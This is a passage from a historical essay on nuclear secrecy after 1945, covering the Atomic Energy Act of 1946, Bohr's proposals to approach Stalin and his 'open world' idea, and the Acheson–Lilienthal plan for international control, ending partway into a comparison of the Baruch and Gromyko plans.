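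In the early years, the harm came from secrecy itself, mainly Germany's, which American officials had no power to lift. They did, however, choose to silence Rotblat.

### Britain and the law of 1946

Congress turned much of the wartime secrecy into permanent law with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act transferred the atomic programme from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publishing the data would do no harm.

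Information is normally public until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret until an official releases it. Lawyers and historians often call it "born secret" because its definition, read literally, includes an idea that a private citizen has just thought of without seeing any government document. The maximum penalty for passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States was death.

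The political mood in 1946 favoured strict rules. In February the press had revealed Soviet spying in Canada, including the case of Nunn May, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Groves may have been the journalists' confidential source. The story strengthened support for a rival bill that would have given the military more control. That bill failed, but the final act restricted information much more than its sponsor had first proposed.

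Britain lost more than any other American ally. It had merged its bomb project into the American one during the war, and its scientists at Los Alamos included Frisch, Peierls and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to cooperate on atomic work, and in 1944 they agreed to continue after the war. The act largely ended that cooperation. Because the agreements were secret, few members of Congress knew about them when they voted, and the rest could not take the promise to Britain into account.

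The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. William Penney, another member of the Los Alamos mission, led the work. The act was only one reason for the decision. Britain had restarted its atomic project after Hiroshima, and its leaders might have wanted their own weapon whatever Congress did. But the exclusion made British scientists spend years and scarce money on problems the Americans had already solved, sometimes with British help. Britain got the bomb anyway, and Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958.

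American legislators had more reason to distrust British security than they knew. After the war Fuchs worked at Harwell, the British atomic research laboratory, and kept meeting his Soviet contact until early 1949. Any new American results that reached Harwell in those years might have gone on to Moscow. The act came too late to protect the design of the plutonium bomb, which Fuchs had already handed over, but it probably limited what he could pass on afterwards. Better vetting would have protected the same information without ending the alliance, although British officials had vetted Fuchs and failed to discover that he was a spy.

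### Secrecy that outlasted the war

The people who set up nuclear secrecy did not expect it to last. Wellerstein told Grace that it grew in stages between 1939 and 1943. Individual physicists first withheld their own papers, then journals screened them, and then civilian officials and finally the Army took over. The scientists thought the secrecy was temporary, and even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. Nobody had considered permanent secrecy workable, he said, yet the bomb's secrets became "perpetual".

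His explanation is historical, but ordinary incentives also favor secrecy. An official may lose a career for releasing a document that later helps an enemy, but will probably face no consequences for withholding a harmless one. The 1946 act strengthened these incentives by making secrecy the default, so that someone had to take responsibility for every release.

Bush had warned Truman in September 1945 that a permanent system of secrecy could not keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists. He also expected Soviet spies to benefit from American research while Americans learned little in return. Research on controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, supports his warning to some extent. The American government classified this work until 1958, when scientists from the United States, Britain and the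 Soviet Union presented their results at a conference in Geneva. A physicist who had been at Los Alamos the year before writes in Inference that "the Russians had more to teach us than we them". Secrecy had kept American researchers from learning from their rivals, although no fusion weapon or power station depended on those results.

The system also became expensive. The US government spends roughly $20 billion a year on classification, according to *Restricted Data*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Wellerstein's 2021 book of that name. That figure covers military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets, so nuclear secrecy accounts for only part of it.

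Wellerstein's claim is easier to accept for fusion research than for the design of the bomb. The original reason for hiding the design ended with Germany's defeat, and Soviet spies had obtained the design by the autumn of 1945. But a working bomb design remains useful to any government that does not yet have one. Releasing it in 1950 would have given the Soviet Union very little new information, but it might have saved a third or fourth country years of work.

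## Why did Bohr want to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb?

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned in London how far the American and British bomb project had got. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr’s mission for an ‘open world’*, writes that Bohr had turned down an invitation to Britain earlier that year because he did not think anyone could build an atomic bomb during the war. He joined the project once he saw that he had been wrong, but he soon worried more about what would come after it. In early 1944 he began urging the British and American governments to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. He wanted this to lead to talks on putting atomic energy under the control of an international body or agreement.

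Bohr expected an arms race between the Soviet Union and its Western allies, and thought the best time to prevent it was while they were still fighting the same enemy. Oppenheimer recalled in a 1964 essay for The New York Review of Books that Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and knew enough about their country to feel certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood.

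### The argument

Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long passages from his memorandum for Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944, and from a supplement of March 1945. His case starts from his expectation that the United States would be ahead of its nearest rival only briefly. He wrote that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

In a letter of 7 September 1944, Bohr gave Roosevelt several reasons to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. A Soviet physics journal printed the letter in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). Bohr wrote that physicists all over the world had known the principles in outline before the war, and that any leaked news of American success had probably made other countries work harder. Once Germany lost, the victors would share whatever its scientists had learned. Bohr also thought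 the work was getting easier. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he told the Prime Minister that the project, though immense, had taken much less effort than people might have expected.

Bohr was right that the lead would be short, and his estimate was far closer than Groves's. The lead would not have been long even without the spies. However, Bohr's reasons hold up less well. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet Union took about 200 German specialists, but that most of the leading scientists had already moved west to avoid the Soviets. One exception was Nikolaus Riehl, who received the highest Soviet honour for his work producing uranium metal. Building a bomb also remained difficult, as the size of the Soviet workforce shows. Oppenheimer thought Bohr had overestimated how much simpler it would get.

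If the American lead was going to be short, it mattered a great deal how the Soviet government learned about the bomb. Bohr thought that an early approach would remove grounds for distrust, while a late one would create them. In the supplement of March 1945 he warned that if the Americans waited until rival efforts were well advanced, their offer might look like "an attempt at coercion", to which no great nation would agree. He also expected the approach to help governments judge one another's sincerity, which they could do only by discussing what each would give up for the sake of control.

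Bohr thought the first step would give up very little. He did not suggest giving Stalin designs or production methods, and he told Roosevelt the approach need not interfere with the project's military purpose. The supplement described a more cautious opening, in which the governments would discuss only what each would do if the well-known prospects of atomic physics came true. Taken literally, this would have let the Americans raise the subject without confirming that they were close to a bomb, although Soviet diplomats would have guessed why they were asking.

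Bohr also suggested that scientists who had known one another before the war could make the first contact without committing their governments. He had spent two decades bringing physicists from different countries to his institute in Copenhagen, and he regarded their cooperation as a model for governments.

Bohr hoped these talks would end in an agreement far more ambitious than the opening. To rule out a secret bomb programme, every country would have to share its scientific discoveries fully and open its major industrial and military plants to international control. Bohr admitted that such concessions were hardly conceivable unless each country received a guarantee of common security in return. He was relatively confident that inspection was technically feasible, because making fissile material requires plants so distinctive that inspectors with a right of access should be able to find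 them.

### Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr had no official position from which to raise this with Roosevelt or Churchill. In Washington he spoke to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt's who already knew about the project in general terms. Frankfurter talked to Roosevelt and reported that the President was impressed and wanted Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt was interested in discussing the matter.

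When Bohr reached London in April 1944, the Soviet embassy had a letter for him from Pyotr Kapitza, inviting him to settle and work in the Soviet Union. Kapitza had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years until the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning after a summer visit home in 1934. Bohr and the British secret service suspected that the letter was a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and they drafted a friendly refusal together.

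Bohr met Churchill on 16 May, while Churchill was preparing the Normandy landings. Henry Dale, the President of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would be lost on a desperately preoccupied Prime Minister. Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with his scientific adviser Lord Cherwell, the F. A. Lindemann to whom Szilard had written about secrecy in 1935, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Bohr's son Aage later said that Churchill had lectured them "like schoolboys", according to johnw's blog post *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*. On 22 May Bohr sent Churchill the letter about the project's size, in which he also passed on Roosevelt's message. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

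Roosevelt met Bohr on 26 August and was much more encouraging. According to Aage's account, as retold on the same blog, they talked for an hour and a half, and Roosevelt said that Churchill often took a hard line at first but came round later. Roosevelt promised to raise Bohr's ideas with Churchill at their next meeting.

Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and on 19 September 1944 initialled a short record of their agreement. The text, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), rejects "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb and calls for the utmost secrecy. They agreed that when a bomb was ready, they might use it against Japan after mature consideration. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill wrote to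 Cherwell that Bohr ought to be locked up or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Oppenheimer thought that the two leaders had completely misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a confidential conversation with Stalin, not an announcement to the world. Oppenheimer was right about what Bohr wanted, but Bohr's own writing may have contributed to the mistake. Neither his letter to Churchill nor the passages he later published from his memorandum mention the Soviet Union. The published passages refer to taking up the question "among the united nations", then the name of the whole wartime alliance, and a busy reader could easily have taken this as a plan to tell dozens of governments.

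A clearer memorandum probably would not have changed the result, because Churchill opposed any approach to Moscow and could block one. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in 1943 not to give third parties any information about the bomb without mutual consent. Roosevelt could have pressed him, but he supported the idea less firmly than Bohr believed. Three days after the Hyde Park agreement, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush that Frankfurter had come to him worried about atomic policy after the war. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the President had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Either Frankfurter had exaggerated Roosevelt's interest, or Roosevelt now wanted to distance himself from it.

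Suspicion of Bohr arose mainly from Kapitza's letter, although he had shown it to the British and answered it with their help. His conversation with Frankfurter, who had no clearance, also counted against him. The people who knew the project best were not alarmed. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reported that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. Cherwell and others also defended him, but he never got to see the President again.

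American officials had trouble finding out what Roosevelt had agreed to. After he died in April 1945, they had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park record, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of it by air with a trusted officer, according to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### Potsdam

Bush passed Bohr's memoranda to Stimson, who soon afterwards set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. On 21 June 1945 the committee agreed that Truman should talk to Stalin about the bomb at the Potsdam conference in July. According to Holloway, it recommended that Truman say the Americans had been working on a bomb and knew the Soviets were too, and that the two countries needed to discuss how to deal with it after the war. This was close to the first step Bohr had proposed, but a year later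 than he had wanted.

Truman said much less. To keep the conversation casual, he left his interpreter behind, walked over to Stalin and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. He didn't say it was an atomic bomb or propose any talks. Accounts of Stalin's answer differ. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, who was standing nearby, heard only a thank you, and Stalin's interpreter said Stalin only nodded. Three Soviet officials who were at the conference later wrote that Stalin spoke afterwards about speeding up the Soviet project, or about the Americans using the bomb to shape the peace.

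Oppenheimer writes that Truman's remark was meant to spare the Americans the worst accusations of double-dealing. It could hardly do more, because Truman had waited until the weapon was ready, which Bohr had specifically warned against, and had then said nothing about controlling it. Holloway finds it striking that Moscow and Washington held no substantive discussion of the bomb for almost a year after Hiroshima. The one exchange he mentions, in December 1945, was about setting up a United Nations commission to discuss it later.

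### Telling Stalin what he already knew

Soviet spies had already reported the Manhattan Project, so telling the Soviet Union in 1944 that the project existed would have given away almost nothing. According to the International Churchill Society, Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated it. A year later he still agreed to keep the project's existence secret from the Soviet government. Bohr's claim that the first step would give away little was therefore stronger than he could have realised.

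But the spying also weakens Bohr's claim about distrust. He assumed the Soviet government could still hear about the bomb first from its allies, but Stalin had known for nearly three years that they were hiding it from him. An approach could only have tried to repair the damage. The concealment did become a lasting grievance. The Soviet journal that printed Bohr's letter in 1985 complained that the Americans had kept the bomb secret even from the ally that carried the main burden of the war. The complaint was official propaganda and left out the spying, but it shows that Soviet writers still found the grievance useful forty years later.

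Spies could tell Stalin what the Americans were building, but less about what they intended to do with it. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and believes that Hiroshima came as a shock to him. Stalin would therefore have learned something new from an offer to discuss control of the bomb, or from a warning about Hiroshima. But a warning risked an earlier Soviet attack on the Japanese. After the bombing, Stalin brought his attack forward by 48 hours so that the war would not end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him.

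Holloway began writing *Stalin and the Bomb* agreeing with Bohr that an offer might have changed Soviet policy, but by the end he no longer agreed. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, and finds it very hard to imagine him seeing the weapon as a common threat. Truman did not see it that way either. Holloway also thinks Stalin might have asked for details and, if the Americans had refused, would probably have taken the disclosure as a threat from a country that had something he lacked. Even so, Holloway believes Truman should have followed the Interim Committee's advice, because plain speaking might have reduced the bomb's "poisonous legacy" in US-Soviet relations.

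Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, was just as doubtful about Stalin. He wrote that nothing he knew of the man gave "any shred of hope" that an early approach would have worked. But he thought that acting on Bohr's advice might at least have cured Americans of their delusions about how effective secrecy was.

These doubts don't settle whether the approach was worth trying. Let p be the chance that it leads to useful talks and B the benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that Stalin takes it as a threat and H the harm if he does, and let c be the value of the information it gives away. The approach is worth making if

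pB > c + qH

Telling Stalin about the bomb would have given away almost nothing, because Soviet spies had already reported on it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that successful talks would have done fifty times as much good as a hostile reaction would have done harm. The approach would then have made sense even if Stalin were ten times as likely to feel threatened as to respond well. The weak point in this argument is the estimate of harm, since a frightened Stalin might have started his crash programme a year earlier. But he would have struggled to make much progress in 1944, when he was short of uranium and still at war with Germany.

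Bohr's advice on timing matters because q was probably lower in August 1944 than at Potsdam. In 1944 the Americans had no finished bomb to threaten anyone with, and the Red Army was doing most of the fighting against Germany. Approaching the Soviets then would very probably not have stopped their bomb, but it had little downside and a better chance of starting a conversation than Truman's remark did.

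### Scientists as go-betweens

The least successful part of Bohr's plan was the idea that scientists could prepare the way. Churchill and Roosevelt treated his one friendly contact in Moscow, Kapitza, as grounds for suspicion. Kapitza also had less influence than Bohr might have hoped. Over his lifetime he wrote about a hundred letters to Stalin, who replied to two. Stalin put him on the committee in charge of the bomb in August 1945, but he soon complained that Beria was running the project like a conductor who couldn't read the score, and withdrew.

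In *Beria’s Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, Beria (1945) cited Bohr's reputation as a firm supporter of international scientific exchange as a reason for sending people to question him. They went to Denmark on the pretext of looking for laboratory equipment that the Germans had taken from the Soviet Union. On 14 and 16 November 1945, Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who worked for the secret police, visited Bohr's institute with 22 questions that Kurchatov and other project scientists had prepared.

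Wellerstein explains in *What Bohr told Beria* (2012) that Terletsky had less than a week's knowledge of nuclear technology. Beria preferred him to an expert because an expert's questions might have revealed to Bohr how much the Soviets already knew.

Bohr answered in generalities. According to the Soviet record, *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1945), he stressed that he had never visited an American plant and did not know how the equipment was designed. Terletsky asked how many neutrons each fission releases, the number that Szilard had tried to keep out of print in 1939. Bohr replied that it was more than two and that the exact value did not matter. Wellerstein points out that it does matter for calculating how much material a bomb needs, and that Bohr undoubtedly knew this. Bohr also said he didn't know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made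 of, which Wellerstein believes was a lie. Wellerstein compared Bohr's answers with the Smyth Report and found essentially nothing that the American government had not already published.

Bohr is unlikely to have given the Soviet project anything it needed, since spies had already described the plutonium bomb to Moscow in detail. Some later accounts treat Kurchatov's surprisingly favourable written evaluation as evidence that Bohr did, but Wellerstein guesses that Kurchatov wanted to keep Beria happy with everyone involved. Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr*, which dates Terletsky's visit to December, also concludes that he went home with only "some atomic generalities".

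Bohr spoke at length only when Terletsky asked whether there was any defence against atomic bombs. He answered that the only defence was international control over all countries, and that no nation could keep atomic energy to itself because others would quickly discover it independently. A week earlier, a British diplomat, Roger Makins, had reported to Groves that Bohr thought the Soviets already knew every essential secret and that America's only advantage was in production. Bohr still kept the details he had promised to protect secret. His conduct shows that a scientist could argue for openness between governments without leaking anything himself, a distinction Churchill had failed to make. But the meeting did nothing to advance international control, since Terletsky had come to collect information and the man he reported to had no interest in Bohr's politics.

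### An open world

After the war, Bohr came to think that openness had to come before an agreement on control. In 1944 he had expected countries to accept inspection and share information as part of the agreement. By 1948 the talks at the United Nations had stalled, and he concluded that governments would not reach an agreement until they trusted each other more. In a memorandum to George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, he therefore proposed that the United States offer "immediate measures towards openness on a mutual basis". Each country would give the others access to any information they wanted about conditions and developments within its borders.

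Marshall listened but did not take up the proposal. In June 1950, after the first Soviet test and shortly before the Korean War, Bohr published it in his open letter to the United Nations. He called for an "open world", in which people would know about social conditions, technical projects and military preparations in every country. That year he refused to support the Stockholm appeal, a public call to abolish nuclear weapons, because he insisted that any solution must start with a full exchange of information.

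Bohr's two proposals need separate defences. In 1944 he asked Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin, in confidence, about the bomb project, which Stalin already knew about. His 1950 proposal went much further, asking whole societies to stop keeping secrets of military importance. Someone can reasonably think that Truman should have spoken frankly to Stalin and still think that Bohr's open world was impossible.

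The obvious objection to Bohr's later proposal is that Stalin's government depended on controlling information and could not open its borders without endangering itself. Bohr partly accepted this, writing that openness would require greater changes in countries that were building new social systems "in temporary seclusion", and that others should help them with the difficulties. But he argued that the offer was worth making even if the Soviet Union rejected it, because a government that refused would be confessing that it lacked confidence in its own cause. Because the openness would be mutual, the United States would not have had to disclose anything to a country that stayed closed.

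This reply assumes that a refusal would embarrass the Soviet government, but the government could prevent much of the embarrassment by hiding the offer from its own people, as it easily did with Bohr's letter. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the first Russian publication of the letter, 35 years after Bohr wrote it. Stalin also had a military reason to refuse. The war had killed some 26 or 27 million of his people and devastated the western part of the country, and he was determined not to show weakness.

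The Soviet Union eventually let foreigners examine some of its nuclear weapons and missile defence work. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits his Soviet colleague Evgeny Velikhov with several initiatives that made this possible between 1986 and 1989. This is good evidence that openness can help end an arms race, and that scientists can help arrange it when a government is willing. Velikhov was Mikhail Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, and Gorbachev had already decided to reform the Soviet system. Bohr had hoped that an offer of openness would lead to that kind of change under Stalin.

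## How would the Acheson–Lilienthal plan have replaced secrecy?

Vannevar Bush, like Bohr, expected the American lead to be short. In September 1944, days after the Hyde Park agreement, he left a meeting with Roosevelt suspecting that the President and Churchill meant to keep the bomb to themselves and control the peace of the world. In a memorandum to James Conant, which Atomic Archive reproduces, he recorded telling Stimson on 25 September that he was "much disturbed". According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he feared that such a policy would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own bomb.

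At Stimson's urging, Bush and Conant wrote a memorandum proposing an alternative to secrecy. They thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, which was about a year too early if they were counting from 1944. The following spring, Groves estimated twenty years. Bush and Conant proposed that all countries freely exchange scientific information through an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's summary, only manufacturing and military details would stay secret. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the memorandum to Roosevelt.

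In November 1945 Bush proposed three steps. First, a United Nations agency would circulate scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. Next, the UN would build up a system of inspection while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after those two steps. This was staged disclosure, in which a government releases information in steps, each tied to a commitment or safeguard already in place.

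The United States still had to decide what to do with the bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the country keep making the explosive material but store it as metal bars, and later invite international inspectors to check. The only loss would be that the country would need time to prepare the material before using it.

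Truman had said on 8 October that the United States would not share the technical methods of making bombs. A Washington newspaper predicted that the Russians would respond by working "with redoubled energy", and the Soviet news agency TASS included the prediction in a digest of press comment. On 15 November Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a more generous Agreed Declaration. They would exchange basic scientific information with any country that did the same, but would withhold details of industrial uses until there were enforceable safeguards.

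The American military thought even industrial uses of atomic energy were too close to weapons. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the Department of State later published, warned that any country producing atomic energy for industry would be a short step from making bombs. The paper called for guarding industrial information as closely as the know-how for the bomb itself.

In December, Secretary of State James Byrnes took a version of Bush's plan to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow, and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the American draft allowed one stage of the plan to begin before the previous one was complete, but TIME's *International Safety in a Package* reported that each stage had to succeed before the next could start. The ministers may have tightened the draft. Either way, information came first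 on the list and inspection last, and Byrnes faced angry senators.

### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and including Bush, Conant and Groves, to study safeguards. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency for electricity and regional development. The other four were Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants worked almost full time for more than seven weeks. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names Oppenheimer as the main author of their findings, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

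In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that outlawing atomic bombs and sending inspectors to check compliance offered no prospect of security. They had started with this idea, which most people had after Hiroshima.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report objected to relying on inspections to enforce a treaty, mainly because making atomic power and making bombs involve many of the same steps. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium, so an inspector who found plutonium would have to work out what its owners intended to do with it. A country could obey the treaty for years while building up a stock of fissile material, then use it to make bombs.

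Inspection on the necessary scale would also cause constant friction. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding one gaseous diffusion plant against theft would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to know where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

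The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that good scientists were unlikely to work as inspectors, and compared the job to enforcing Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they inspected, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also worry that others were cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

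Bohr had been more hopeful about inspection because the plants were so distinctive. The consultants agreed that a complete secret programme, from the mine to the bomb, would be too large to hide. But they thought inspectors could rely on this only if the plants were illegal, so that finding one would prove a violation.

### Controlling uranium instead of knowledge

The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium, a metal that can supply fissile material once a uranium reactor is running. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would research atomic explosives.

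The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of three problems: getting the raw materials, making fissile material of the right quality and quantity, or turning that material into a weapon. Governments and private firms could do everything else, some of it under licence. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely. Universities could run small research reactors, which would never hold or produce enough fissile material to be dangerous. The consultants also considered some large power reactors safe, though they were less sure about these.

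Under these rules, an inspector would not have to guess at motives, because a uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation whatever its owners said the uranium was for. The Authority could also choose ores and enrichment methods partly for ease of auditing. If it suspected illegal work somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

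According to Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, this approach came from Oppenheimer's belief that international control could not rest on secrecy. Nobody can make a bomb from knowledge alone, so the Authority could let the knowledge spread as long as it controlled the uranium.

The plan therefore depended on uranium being scarce enough to control. The consultants expected prospectors to find new deposits, but believed that rich ones occurred only in special geological conditions, which would limit the areas to watch. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s uranium had proved too abundant for control of the mines to work. Groves had made the same mistake about ore.

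The Authority's research was meant to keep it ahead of anyone trying to evade it. Oak Ridge's enrichment plants were hard to hide because they were enormous and used a great deal of power, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this. The Authority had to find any smaller and cheaper method before anyone else did. For the same reason it would have studied new bomb designs, even though this would have given an organisation created to prevent atomic war the world's only legal nuclear weapons laboratory.

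### What if a country seized the plants?

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stocks among several countries. A government that seized those on its own territory would not gain much, because other countries would have similar plants within their borders and could start making weapons too.

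A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) estimates that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war.

That year of warning depended on how much usable material a government found when it took over. Plutonium in bomb-ready form would shorten it, so the consultants wanted stocks kept small or in a form unsuitable for weapons. The plan also relied on other governments to act on the warning but did not say what they should do, and some of them might have spent the year arguing over how to respond.

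Spreading the plants would also have disadvantaged the United States, because other countries would gain trained staff and a working industry that they did not yet have. The consultants accepted this because, they wrote, other nations' only security against American bombs was America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own.

### What the United States would tell, and when

The consultants divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical things. The United States could hand over plants, bombs and stocks of material slowly, and stop if the agreement broke down, but it could never take back information it had released. The consultants therefore wanted it to release knowledge in stages and keep its physical advantage for longer.

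Acheson's committee described four points at which the United States would have to release information.

| Point in the process | What the United States would release | What it would still keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| The UN and national parliaments discuss the plan | Enough theory and description to judge whether the plan could work | Most of the remaining science, industrial know-how and the design of the bomb |
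| Governments approve the plan and set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Industrial know-how and the design of the bomb |
| The Authority is ready to start industrial production | The technology and know-how it needs for the plants | The design of the bomb |
| The Authority takes over research on explosives | The design of the bomb | Nothing the Authority needs |

The first release of information had to come before anyone had made a commitment. Foreign delegates could not judge a plan for controlling atomic energy unless they understood atomic energy, and Barnard and colleagues wanted them to know enough to see that the Americans had not left out anything important. The information was mostly qualitative, with much of it about peaceful uses, and included almost no know-how.

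Acheson's committee estimated how much time the first release of information would save a country trying to build a bomb. If the country had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build one in five years, the release might save it as much as one year. If it was working more slowly, the release would save it very little time. Groves signed this estimate with the others. The committee added that it seriously doubted whether any country except Britain or Canada could build a bomb in five years.

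The consultants were less willing to give a figure. They thought that receiving all the theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time at all. Theory would help by ruling out methods that did not work and settling some features of the design. It would also let engineers work on several steps at once instead of waiting for earlier results. But a rival would still face years of industrial work, and nobody in Washington knew how far the Soviet Union had got.

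A committee of seven senior scientists had already recommended releasing most of this information. In December 1945, they sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets into three classes, assuming there would be no international control. They wanted to release the first class immediately and the second eventually, because continued secrecy would hold back American science. The third class, which covered weapons and production plants, would stay secret. When the consultants compared this list with what UN delegates needed to know, they found that much of it was public or in the first class. The rest made up about a third of the second class. The United States would therefore release some facts earlier than it otherwise might have, but none that the committee wanted to keep secret permanently.

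Because of espionage, the plan would have given away even less than it appeared to. Fuchs and Hall had already passed Soviet scientists the bomb design that the plan held back until the last stage. The first release would have helped the Soviet Union mainly as the Smyth Report did, by giving ordinary engineers a text they could read openly. Other countries had no such spies and would have learned more, but few had the industry to use that knowledge soon.

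After the first release, the United States would still have its bombs, uranium, plants and experienced staff. Acheson's committee left the American government to decide later when to stop making bombs. The plan did not require it to stop when the talks began, or even when the Authority opened. If the agreement collapsed, the Americans would still be ahead and could take over the plants on their territory.

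The consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years even without an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years and five months after they finished their report. Because the American advantage was going to disappear so soon anyway, the plan asked the United States to give up less than it seemed to in 1946.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report also warned against releasing too little information. If the Authority received information late, it could not plan its plants or train its staff, and might never start work. Once governments had agreed on a schedule for releasing information, the United States would have to keep to it.

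A Soviet reader would easily have noticed that the schedule was fairly specific about American information but left open when the United States would give up its bombs. The Authority's first job was to take control of raw materials, which meant sending geologists and mining engineers into other countries. The Soviet Union might therefore have had to open its territory while the United States was still building bombs.

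### The mistake about denaturing

The consultants wanted to leave as much of the atomic industry as possible to governments and private companies, but a power reactor of useful size would hold enough fissile material for weapons. They thought they could make such reactors safe by denaturing the material, which means mixing it with another isotope of the same element so that it still works in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Because the isotopes are chemically identical, a country would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to separate them.

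The Acheson–Lilienthal report estimated that a country diverting the material from one reactor that ran on denatured fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs. These safer reactors could supply only about half of the world's atomic power, because their fuel had to come from the Authority's dangerous reactors, which would generate roughly as much power themselves.

Newspaper readers got the impression that denaturing had made atomic energy harmless, and they could not check because the technical facts were secret. Groves called together twelve leading Manhattan Project scientists, whose statement appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, two of the consultants, signed it. The scientists explained that denaturing alone could not make the system safe, and that the consultants had never claimed it could.

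They also gave a less reassuring estimate of the delay. Building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had a plant might need only months. They considered it unwise to count on even one year of warning without good evidence that no such plant existed. They added that denatured material could in some cases still be used to make a weapon, though a much weaker one.

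That last point is most serious for plutonium. Heavily diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 prevents a bomb until somebody enriches the uranium again. The natural choice for diluting plutonium is a heavier isotope, plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split on their own. This spontaneous splitting had ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb, but not an implosion bomb. More plutonium-240 makes a bomb weaker and less predictable, but does not stop it from exploding. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible, which is right for plutonium but too strong for uranium.

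The plan could have worked despite this mistake, but the Authority would have had to run most of the plutonium power reactors itself or accept a shorter warning. Running them itself would have left governments and companies with a smaller share of the industry, and that share was one of the plan's attractions.

### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present an American plan to the new UN commission. Baruch kept the Authority but changed several important terms. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. His plan removed the veto in atomic matters, which the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members of the Security Council normally held over its decisions. He also gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining, and made the first step a survey of raw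 materials, including those in the Soviet Union.

Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, and a few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking the steps in the opposite order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | A survey of raw materials | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
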